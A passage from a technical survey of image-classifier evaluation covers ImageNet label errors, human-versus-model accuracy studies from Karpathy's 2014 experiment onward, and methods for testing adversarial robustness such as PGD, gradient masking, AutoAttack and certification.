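For ImageNet-A, the calculation gives $(0.1480 - 0.0257) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433$ images, or 5.8% of the set. This is compatible with Guo's 10% because the method counts no errors among the 3,959 images on which the models disagree. For ImageNetV2, the human relabelling that Guo used found that 11.9% of labels were wrong, also well above the estimated minimum.

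The two studies differ more in their conclusions. Volkov and colleagues infer that ImageNet-A amplifies ImageNet's labelling errors because 14.8% is 5.8 times 2.6%, while Guo finds no measurable increase. The ratio does not establish amplification, because the 14.8% is the rate of conflict with ImageNet-A's labels and the 2.6% is the models' own error rate on ImageNet after label correction. Guo compares wrong labels in both datasets.

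Even the 5.8% is a true minimum only if the two models share mistakes as rarely on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues state this assumption, but it is doubtful for photographs chosen to confuse a classifier. If shared mistakes are more common there, some of the 433 labels counted as wrong are correct. The assumption is more plausible for ImageNetV2 than for any set built from images that classifiers got wrong.

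### What correction does to rankings

Correcting the labels changes scores on ImageNet-Hard more than it changes the order of the models. For the part of the dataset that comes from ImageNet, Guo found that adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gave credit for matching a wrong original label. Among the images in which annotators had found at least one class, accepting only the classes they found raised the same model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, though the true gain could be zero. The model lost credit for matching some wrong labels and gained credit for objects it had named correctly.

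Under the stricter scoring, about 96% of all pairs among the 103 models kept their order, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places, though models with similar scores near the top could still change order. Conclusions about a whole group of models can be less stable than the ranking. For 22 models trained on images and text, correcting the answers across all of ImageNet-Hard raised average effective robustness from −3.7 to +2.1 points. That reversal is weak evidence, because two language models supplied the corrections for images from outside ImageNet. On the half with human corrections, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4.

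Some ImageNet images remain difficult after wrongly labelled ones are removed. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that are correctly labelled and show a single class, according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. Thirty-six models not used in the filtering averaged 79% accuracy on the full validation set, 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444. Some of these models changed rank by as many as eight places between the two filtered sets. Chance could explain part of that change, since a score of 44% on 444 images has a 95% confidence interval of almost five points either way.

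## Are image classifiers more accurate than people?

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the strongest classifiers are about as accurate as the best trained person. In a 2022 comparison, the top model made roughly 12 fewer mistakes per 1,000 images than that person, who was slightly more accurate than the model on everyday objects and made most of their mistakes on animals. Researchers have compared convolutional networks with five trained people. The best network matched the people's average on ImageNet's validation photographs but scored below all five on newly collected ones. Claims of superhuman accuracy go back to 2015 and relied on the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Stanford.

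### Where the 5% figure comes from

GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%. To find out how well a person would do, Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 classes, as he describes in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014). The list grouped similar classes together and showed 13 example photographs from the training set for each class. The annotator could scroll or search the list and picked five classes, the same number of guesses the networks had.

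Karpathy first considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers or students, then asked colleagues who already knew the contest, but they found the task too hard. Even when he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 classes, people kept overlooking classes and had error rates of 13% to 15%. He eventually did the work himself, practising on 500 validation images and then labelling 1,500 test images. He averaged about one image per minute, though identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several minutes.

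Karpathy's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the experiment, calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for this difference. They used a test meant for separate samples of images. A paired test suits the data better and gives slightly stronger evidence. The published totals imply that Karpathy alone was right on 72 images and GoogLeNet alone on 46. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to Karpathy would occur about 1% of the time.

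A second annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images. Nearly half of this person's mistakes came from failing to notice the correct class in the list. In February 2015 Karpathy added to his account that human accuracy varies with effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of dedicated experts might reach an error of 3%, or 2% at best.

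The two annotators both labeled 204 of the same images, and both were wrong on only five of them (2.4%), while GoogLeNet's error on those images was 4.9%. The 2.4% figure is an optimistic estimate of what two people could achieve together, because it allows ten guesses per image and assumes that someone knows which annotator to believe.

### What the person and the network got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the 102 images that GoogLeNet got wrong and the 76 that Karpathy got wrong. The table shows how many errors they attributed to each main cause.

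| Cause | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
| Confusion of similar classes, such as dog breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator did not know the class was on the list | does not apply | 18 |
| Example photographs did not show the class's full variety | does not apply | 4 |

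Two-thirds of Karpathy's errors are in the last three rows, and these reflect gaps in knowledge more than failures to see the object. An annotator may see a brown dog clearly but reject "kelpie" because all 13 examples show black dogs. GoogLeNet more often missed things that are obvious to a person, such as sunglasses on someone in the distance or an ant on a flower stem.

### The claims of 2015

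In February 2015, a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and called it the first published result to surpass humans on the ImageNet challenge. Google later reported 4.82% and Baidu reported 4.58%, though Baidu's result was disputed.

All three claims compare an error measured on 100,000 test images with Karpathy's error on 1,500. His 5.1% error has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 points, which includes all three results. Microsoft's error differs from his by about two photographs in 1,500. Microsoft also averaged the outputs of six networks, and the best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images. If Karpathy had avoided the 18 errors he made because he didn't know the list of classes, his error would have been 3.9%, lower than any of the three.

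He and colleagues noted that people struggle with fine distinctions and unfamiliar classes, and wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Their system made no errors on 113 classes but failed on 49% of the "letter opener" images and 38% of the "spotlight" images. Microsoft repeated the caution about human vision in its announcement, but also wrote of the algorithm "eclipsing human understanding". The evidence supported only the narrower claim that, with five guesses per image, the best systems had become about as accurate as one well-practised person.

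### Five trained people against 72 networks

Shankar and colleagues ran a more thorough test in 2019 and 2020, with five of the paper's authors as the human participants. Each person and network gave one answer per image, and the team scored the answers by multi-label accuracy.

The participants prepared for about two months on validation images that were not in the test. They practised telling apart similar classes within difficult groups such as dogs, monkeys and insects, with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide to 431 classes. They then labelled 1,000 validation images and 1,000 ImageNetV2 images, shuffled together, over four weeks. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some images took up to 40 minutes.

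The table compares them with three convolutional networks. The ResNeXt, the most accurate of the study's 72 models, was pretrained on a billion Instagram photographs. "Objects" are the 590 classes of inanimate things.

| | All classes, validation | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, validation | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
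| ResNeXt | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the validation images, the ResNeXt beat two of the five people and scored about the same as their average of 95.2%. Person E scored 1.8 points higher than the ResNeXt (p = 0.037), but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because E was the highest scorer of the five. The results are much clearer on ImageNetV2, where even person A, the least accurate, beat the ResNeXt. On objects, every person beat every network on both sets of photographs.

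The networks of early 2015 had matched one person's top-5 error. But Shankar and colleagues found that their five trained participants were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than those networks when each had a single guess and any valid answer counted.

One weakness is that the people who took the test also helped decide which answers were correct. Persons A, B and C had reviewed the test images for the earlier relabelling, so they avoided looking at them for six months before the test. D and E had never seen the images and did about as well as C, which suggests that memory gave little advantage. In the final review, nobody could see their own answers, and the team mixed in randomly chosen network predictions. But all five had learned the classes from the same guide, so any mistaken definition in it would have favoured them over the networks.

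### The 2022 rescoring

Vasudevan and colleagues compared person E's answers on the 1,000 validation images with those of ViT-3B and a second model, Greedy Soups, made by averaging the weights of several trained copies of a network. They scored the answers against the labels they had updated while reviewing the models' mistakes.

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
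| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

ViT-3B's overall lead over person E is about four images, and person E's lead on objects is about five. Both leads are too small to show which is more accurate. Greedy Soups made about 14 mistakes, and person E made about 26. That difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if they both failed on at least two of the same images, and narrowly misses significance if they had no failures in common. So Greedy Soups was probably more accurate than person E on this mixture of classes.

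The updated labels may favour the models somewhat, because the panel re-examined the models' apparent mistakes but not person E's. If a similar review had accepted five of person E's 26 rejected answers, person E would have moved ahead of ViT-3B. It might have accepted fewer, since Shankar and colleagues had already checked all the human answers once. The rescoring also left out ImageNetV2, where people had their largest lead in 2020.

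### How dog breeds decide the result

Shankar and colleagues count 118 dog classes among the 1,000. Leaving them out raises person E's accuracy on the validation images to 98.7%, but the ResNeXt's only to 96.0%. With one test image per class, these figures imply that dogs caused more than half of person E's mistakes and about a fifth of the ResNeXt's. Person E labeled roughly 86% of the dogs correctly, and the ResNeXt roughly 92%.

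Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. All 72 models failed on the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

The overall winner therefore depends on which classes are on the list. Suppose a share $w$ of the test images show objects and the rest show organisms. Using the 2022 scores, person E and ViT-3B are equally accurate when

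$$99.0\,w + 95.4\,(1-w) = 98.1\,w + 97.4\,(1-w),$$

which gives $w \approx 0.69$. Objects make up 59% of ImageNet's classes. If they made up more than 69%, person E would lead, with no change in how well either recognises anything. For Greedy Soups the corresponding share is about 94%, so its overall lead would survive most changes to the list.

A person with expert knowledge of dogs would also do better. Shankar and colleagues consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience on the hardest labels, but the judge did not take the test. They compared classifiers with people who had spent weeks studying animals, so their results provide little evidence about specialists.

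### People and networks on distorted images

People do not need to tell dog breeds apart when they choose among broad categories. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used 16 such categories, among them "chair", "dog" and "airplane". The researchers tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further visual processing. Each experiment had four to ten participants, most of whom labelled over a thousand pictures.

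Ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k were less accurate than people. Training on more images narrowed the gap more than changing the architecture did. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million additional images, was far more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, while people did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

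Adversarial training did not help with these distortions. Among five ResNet-50 networks, those with stronger adversarial training did worse on randomly degraded images, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

Networks trained on web images have probably seen many blurred and noisy ones, so their success on such distortions may come from familiarity. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online. In one, thousands of small pictures form a mosaic of the original. Others cut the image into bent vertical lines, cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, or brighten and darken alternate squares. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories.

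The best models were far more accurate than the best person on images with stickers, geometric shapes or the brightness pattern. They were about equal on the other three distortions, though people were more accurate than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Older ResNets were much less accurate than people on these three distortions.

Li and colleagues picked the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition, so the result does not describe any single model or person. This favours people, because their scores are noisier. Each person labelled 600 images on average, or about 20 for each distortion and strength if the images were spread evenly, so the best of 19 such scores will usually be higher than that person's true accuracy. The models' large leads on three distortions are therefore convincing, and the models may also be ahead on the other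 three, where the scores were tied.

### Do they fail on the same images?

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can fail on completely different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, written $\kappa$. It corrects the similarity measured by Mania and colleagues for agreement by chance. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent, then

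$$ \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. The correction for chance matters because two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same image.

In the 2014 experiment, Karpathy and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images and both wrong on 30, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.921$. Their accuracies give $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.888$, and $\kappa$ is about 0.30. For the two human annotators, the same calculation on their 204 shared images gives about 0.23. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on five shared errors, but there is no sign that people agreed with each other more than with the network. Many human errors on that test came from gaps in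 each person's knowledge of the classes.

On altered images with 16 categories, Geirhos and colleagues found a clearer difference. People tended to fail on the same sketches as other people, and networks on the same sketches as other networks. On sketches, $\kappa$ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small transformer. It fell to 0.44 between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on pictures repainted in artistic styles. Changing the training images thus altered the errors more than changing the architecture did, both on sketches and on most of the other sets they checked.

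Some models trained on hundreds of millions of images, including CLIP and a convolutional network trained on 940 million, made more human-like errors on sketches. They did not do so on the 12 sets where the best models beat people, and higher accuracy on those sets brought no closer match with human errors. On their new distortions, Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for the match between human and model errors, about the same range as in 2021, although the models had become much more accurate. A classifier with human-level accuracy may therefore fail on pictures that people find easy.

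### What a fair comparison must equalize

The four experiments gave people very different conditions.

| Experiment | Viewing time | Practice | Answer | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2014 | unlimited, about a minute | 500 images | five of 1,000 classes | the original label |
| Shankar and colleagues | unlimited, median 26 seconds | two months | one of 1,000 classes | any accepted class |
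| Geirhos and colleagues | 0.2 seconds | 320 undistorted images | one of 16 categories | the image's category |
| Li and colleagues | 2.5 seconds | two warm-up blocks | one of 16 categories | the image's category |

**Viewing time.** A convolutional network does the same amount of computation for every image, while a person can look again. Geirhos and colleagues kept viewing times short to make the comparison fair to networks, and acknowledge that people might do better with more time. Short viewing is unlikely to explain the best models' entire lead on distorted images, because people given 2.5 seconds still did worse than these models on three of six distortions. In the 1,000-class test, people's accuracy did not depend only on long viewing. On validation images that people typically labelled within a minute, all five participants scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for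 the ResNeXt. Those images were partly selected for being easy for people, so the comparison somewhat favours the participants.

Human accuracy on ImageNet depends on practice. Karpathy's colleagues had error rates of up to 15%, while he reached 5.1% after practising. Classifiers therefore beat nearly anyone who has not studied the class list, and did so well before 2015. Networks learn from about 1,300 labelled photographs per class, far more than any participant studied, though people have a lifetime of seeing ordinary objects. Training also matters for distorted images. When Li and colleagues trained a large transformer on their own distortions, its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45% to 81%. People had no comparable training, so a fair test would have to compare them with models that had not seen the distortions either.

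Allowing five guesses per image favors people who know the list of classes. ImageNet has five turtle classes, as Shankar and colleagues point out, and a person must learn this before using all five guesses on them. Using sixteen broad categories removes this advantage, but undistorted photographs then become too easy to show differences between strong classifiers. The transformer that scored 45% on mosaics classified 99.8% of ordinary photographs correctly. The superhuman results on distorted images therefore concern recognition of broad categories under difficult conditions, and cannot be combined with the 1,000-class results into one ranking.

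Top-1 accuracy on the original labels is the least fair way to compare networks with people. When an image shows several objects, the original label names only one, and networks gain an advantage by learning which one is usually labeled. Accepting any valid class removes this advantage, as long as reviewers check human and machine answers equally carefully and don't know which is which.

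## How is adversarial robustness tested, and why were many reported figures too high?

Researchers test a network's robustness by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. If the attack misses changes to the images that would fool the network, this count is too high. Researchers tested many defences with such weak attacks. When other teams retested them with stronger attacks, the robust accuracy of several defences fell from between 30% and 60% to zero or nearly zero. Adversarially trained networks usually lost only a few percentage points.

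### How PGD works

Most tests build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. PGD changes an image in small steps, each meant to raise the network's loss. If $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size, the next image is

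$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. If a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original in the image, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ sets it to the nearest allowed value.

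Suppose the budget is 4 and the step size is 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value was 120 in the original photograph, and earlier steps have raised it to 123. Its gradient is +0.03, so the attack raises it to 125, and the projection brings it back to 124. A green value was originally 80 and is now 81. Its gradient is −0.5, so the attack lowers it to 79, which is within the limit. PGD updates all 150,528 colour values this way at once, then computes a new gradient for the altered image.

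The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that needs less computation than PGD. It takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image, whereas PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget. Testers can run PGD from several random points and count the network as fooled on an image if any run succeeds.

### How the settings change the result

The table shows how one network's measured accuracy depended on the attack. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained the network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

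| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

On a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their own results have held up well in later tests, where a stronger set of attacks left their MNIST network with 88.5% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network with 44.0%. But PGD has failed badly on other networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to the fixed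 step size and the usual loss function.

If PGD's steps are too large, it jumps past the perturbations that would fool the network, and if they are too small, it stays near its starting point. Croce and Hein cite *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) as evidence of how much step size matters. They also found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps, so an attack of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than one of 50.

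The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Scaling up the network's scores can cause this without changing its decisions. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a score of 20. Multiplying all the scores by 10 increases the lead to 200, and the runner-up's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero.

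Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. An attack with the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.7%, while attacks with other objectives lowered it to about 41%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

They proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the loss is

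$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the loss, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. The loss is positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

Across 43 networks, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Automatic step-size adjustment lowered these averages to 54.0% and 48.5%. On average, the choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice of step size.

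### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker while perturbations that fool the network still exist. For example, suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 8 before the network processes the image. Values of 122 and 122.1 both become 120, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But an attacker with a budget of 4 can still raise 122 to 126, which the defence rounds to 128, so the network's input changes by 8, twice the attacker's budget.

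A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because PGD would barely lower the accuracy of either the rounding network or a network that no perturbation could fool.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which defences mask gradients and how to attack each. Some defences mask the gradient with rounding or similar operations. The attacker runs the defence as normal but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice may not suit the next. The attacker averages the gradients over many random choices. Defences that run a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or become extremely large, and the attacker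 avoids this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

### Defences that failed, 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partially.

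Two of the defeated defences were for ImageNet. One altered each image before classification, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. Its developers had reported over 60% top-1 accuracy under their strongest attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. The other defence resized each image to a random size and padded it at random. Its developers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these random patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on the images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over random patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a budget of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten of ten trials.

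The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's robustness below the claimed level.

Later in 2018, a defence for ImageNet failed because it had been tested with too few attack steps. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, added a penalty to adversarial training whenever a network gave different class scores to an image and its attacked copy. It reported 27.9% accuracy with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, used the developers' test code but raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. That change alone lowered accuracy considerably, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%.

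The defence had made the loss more uneven around each image, so PGD needed more steps, but it still succeeded. The original test also used a targeted attack, which tries to make the network predict one particular wrong class, chosen at random. Accepting any wrong class makes the attacker's task easier, and Engstrom and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.1% that way. They tested the weights that the developers had released. The developers accepted the result but said that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased networks.

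An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Almost no new defences were tested with one in 2017, but about a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from three leading conferences to find out whether this had made the reported figures reliable. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of a network with no defence. They had chosen defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but they did not choose them according to whether the attacks succeeded.

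None of these attacks needed new techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others had maximised a loss that could be high even when the network still classified the input correctly, so even a perfect search might not have fooled the network. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the developers had, usually plain gradient steps on a better loss.

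They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gave lower robustness than adversarial training alone. A network trained against a weak attack does not learn to resist a strong one. Athalye and colleagues had seen the same loss of robustness with a defence that converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, but their attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept an accuracy of 47%.

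### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a standard test called AutoAttack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The last column shows, for each attack, the largest gap between the accuracy it left on a network and the accuracy left by the best of the four on the same network.

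| Attack | How it searches | What it guards against | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | a badly chosen step size | 89 points |
| APGD with DLR loss | the same, aimed at nine likely wrong classes in turn | gradients that vanish because of the scale of the scores | under 12 points |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | masking that stops PGD but not a search of this kind | 59 points |
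| Square Attack | tries random changes and observes only the scores | useless gradients of any kind | 70 points |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

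Results for the k-winners-take-all defence show why AutoAttack needs several kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues also broke this defence, as one of their thirteen. In each layer, the network keeps only the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, and this makes the gradient unreliable. The network had 79.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its developers reported 52.4% under attack. FAB didn't fool it on any images, while the two versions of APGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

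Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In tests of 49 networks without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one, where the two figures were within 0.03 points of each other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The defences that remained strongest were nearly all variants of adversarial training, and most of these lost less than six points.

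Only two of the re-tests in the main results were on ImageNet, both of adversarially trained networks. One network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 33.4% to 27.6% when each colour value could change by up to 4/255. The other's fell from 35.1% to 28.3% with a perturbation length of up to 3. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points, so random variation in the choice of images is unlikely to explain drops of about six and seven points.

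### What AutoAttack can miss

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, so they may fail against a defence that first rounds or otherwise processes the image. That would leave only Square Attack, with a single run of 5,000 tries. A tester could get a much lower accuracy by replacing the gradient of the processing step, as Athalye and colleagues did, but AutoAttack does not do this automatically.

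Random defences need a different version of the test, which averages 20 gradients at each step and leaves out FAB, because FAB's perturbations only just cross the boundary between two classes and stop working when the network changes slightly. With this version, Croce and Hein cut one reported CIFAR-10 figure from 52.8% to 26.3%. More complicated random defences can still give misleading results. In *diffusion purification*, an image generator removes noise from each picture before a network classifies it. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of the evaluation literature, Talluri (2026) reports that this defence's apparent robustness collapsed when researchers in 2025 computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

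A fixed test can also lead to overfitting, because the version of a network with the best AutoAttack score may be one on which these four attacks happen to miss adversarial examples. Talluri describes a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of settings. Choosing settings by measured robustness could favour those combinations. The review also mentions an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

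RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust networks, deals with these limits in two ways. It restricts the kinds of defence it accepts, to exclude those that only disable gradient-based attacks. It also lists each network's lowest known accuracy under attack next to its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

### Testing the tests, 2025 and 2026

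Even an attack with a familiar name can be weak if the software implements it badly. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise results from AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same limit on how often it could run the network. Let $R_a(\varepsilon)$ be the accuracy that attack $a$ leaves at budget $\varepsilon$, and $R_*(\varepsilon)$ the accuracy left when the best attack is chosen separately for each image. AttackBench scores an attack by its optimality,

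$$\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \big(R(0) - R_a(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \big(R(0) - R_*(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon},$$

where $R(0)$ is clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attacks leave no image correct. An optimality of 50% means that the attack removed half as much accuracy, over all budgets, as the combination did.

On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found that some attacks crashed under certain conditions. A paper that reports "robust accuracy under APGD" without naming the software therefore omits a detail that could greatly change the result.

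Some researchers have looked for signs of robustness during an attack, such as how smoothly the loss rises. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average losses followed similar curves and differed by only 0.05 at the end, yet their robust accuracies were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is.

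The comparison does not quite support this, because the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1 and the two accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar loss curves are expected. The experiment is better evidence that robustness at one budget can be a very poor predictor of robustness at twice that budget.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure robustness at all perturbation budgets at once. Their attacks look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image. If $d(x)$ is the size of the perturbation found for image $x$, the robust accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$. They used 17 defended networks to choose combinations of these attacks, then tested the combinations on 13 other networks, five of which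 were for ImageNet.

On those five networks, with the usual budget of 4/255 per colour value, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the largest new combination, leaving 0.1 to 0.9 points less accuracy. With a perturbation length of up to 3, the new combination was stronger on all five, and it reduced one network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore remains a good test for the most common ImageNet threat model, but it can overstate robust accuracy by several points under the length rule, at least for networks like these, which were trained to resist changes per colour value. Scionis and colleagues warn that the new combinations do not give faithful results for defences that mask gradients, since all the attacks in them follow gradients.

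### Certified robustness

Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound comes from certificates, which are proofs that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

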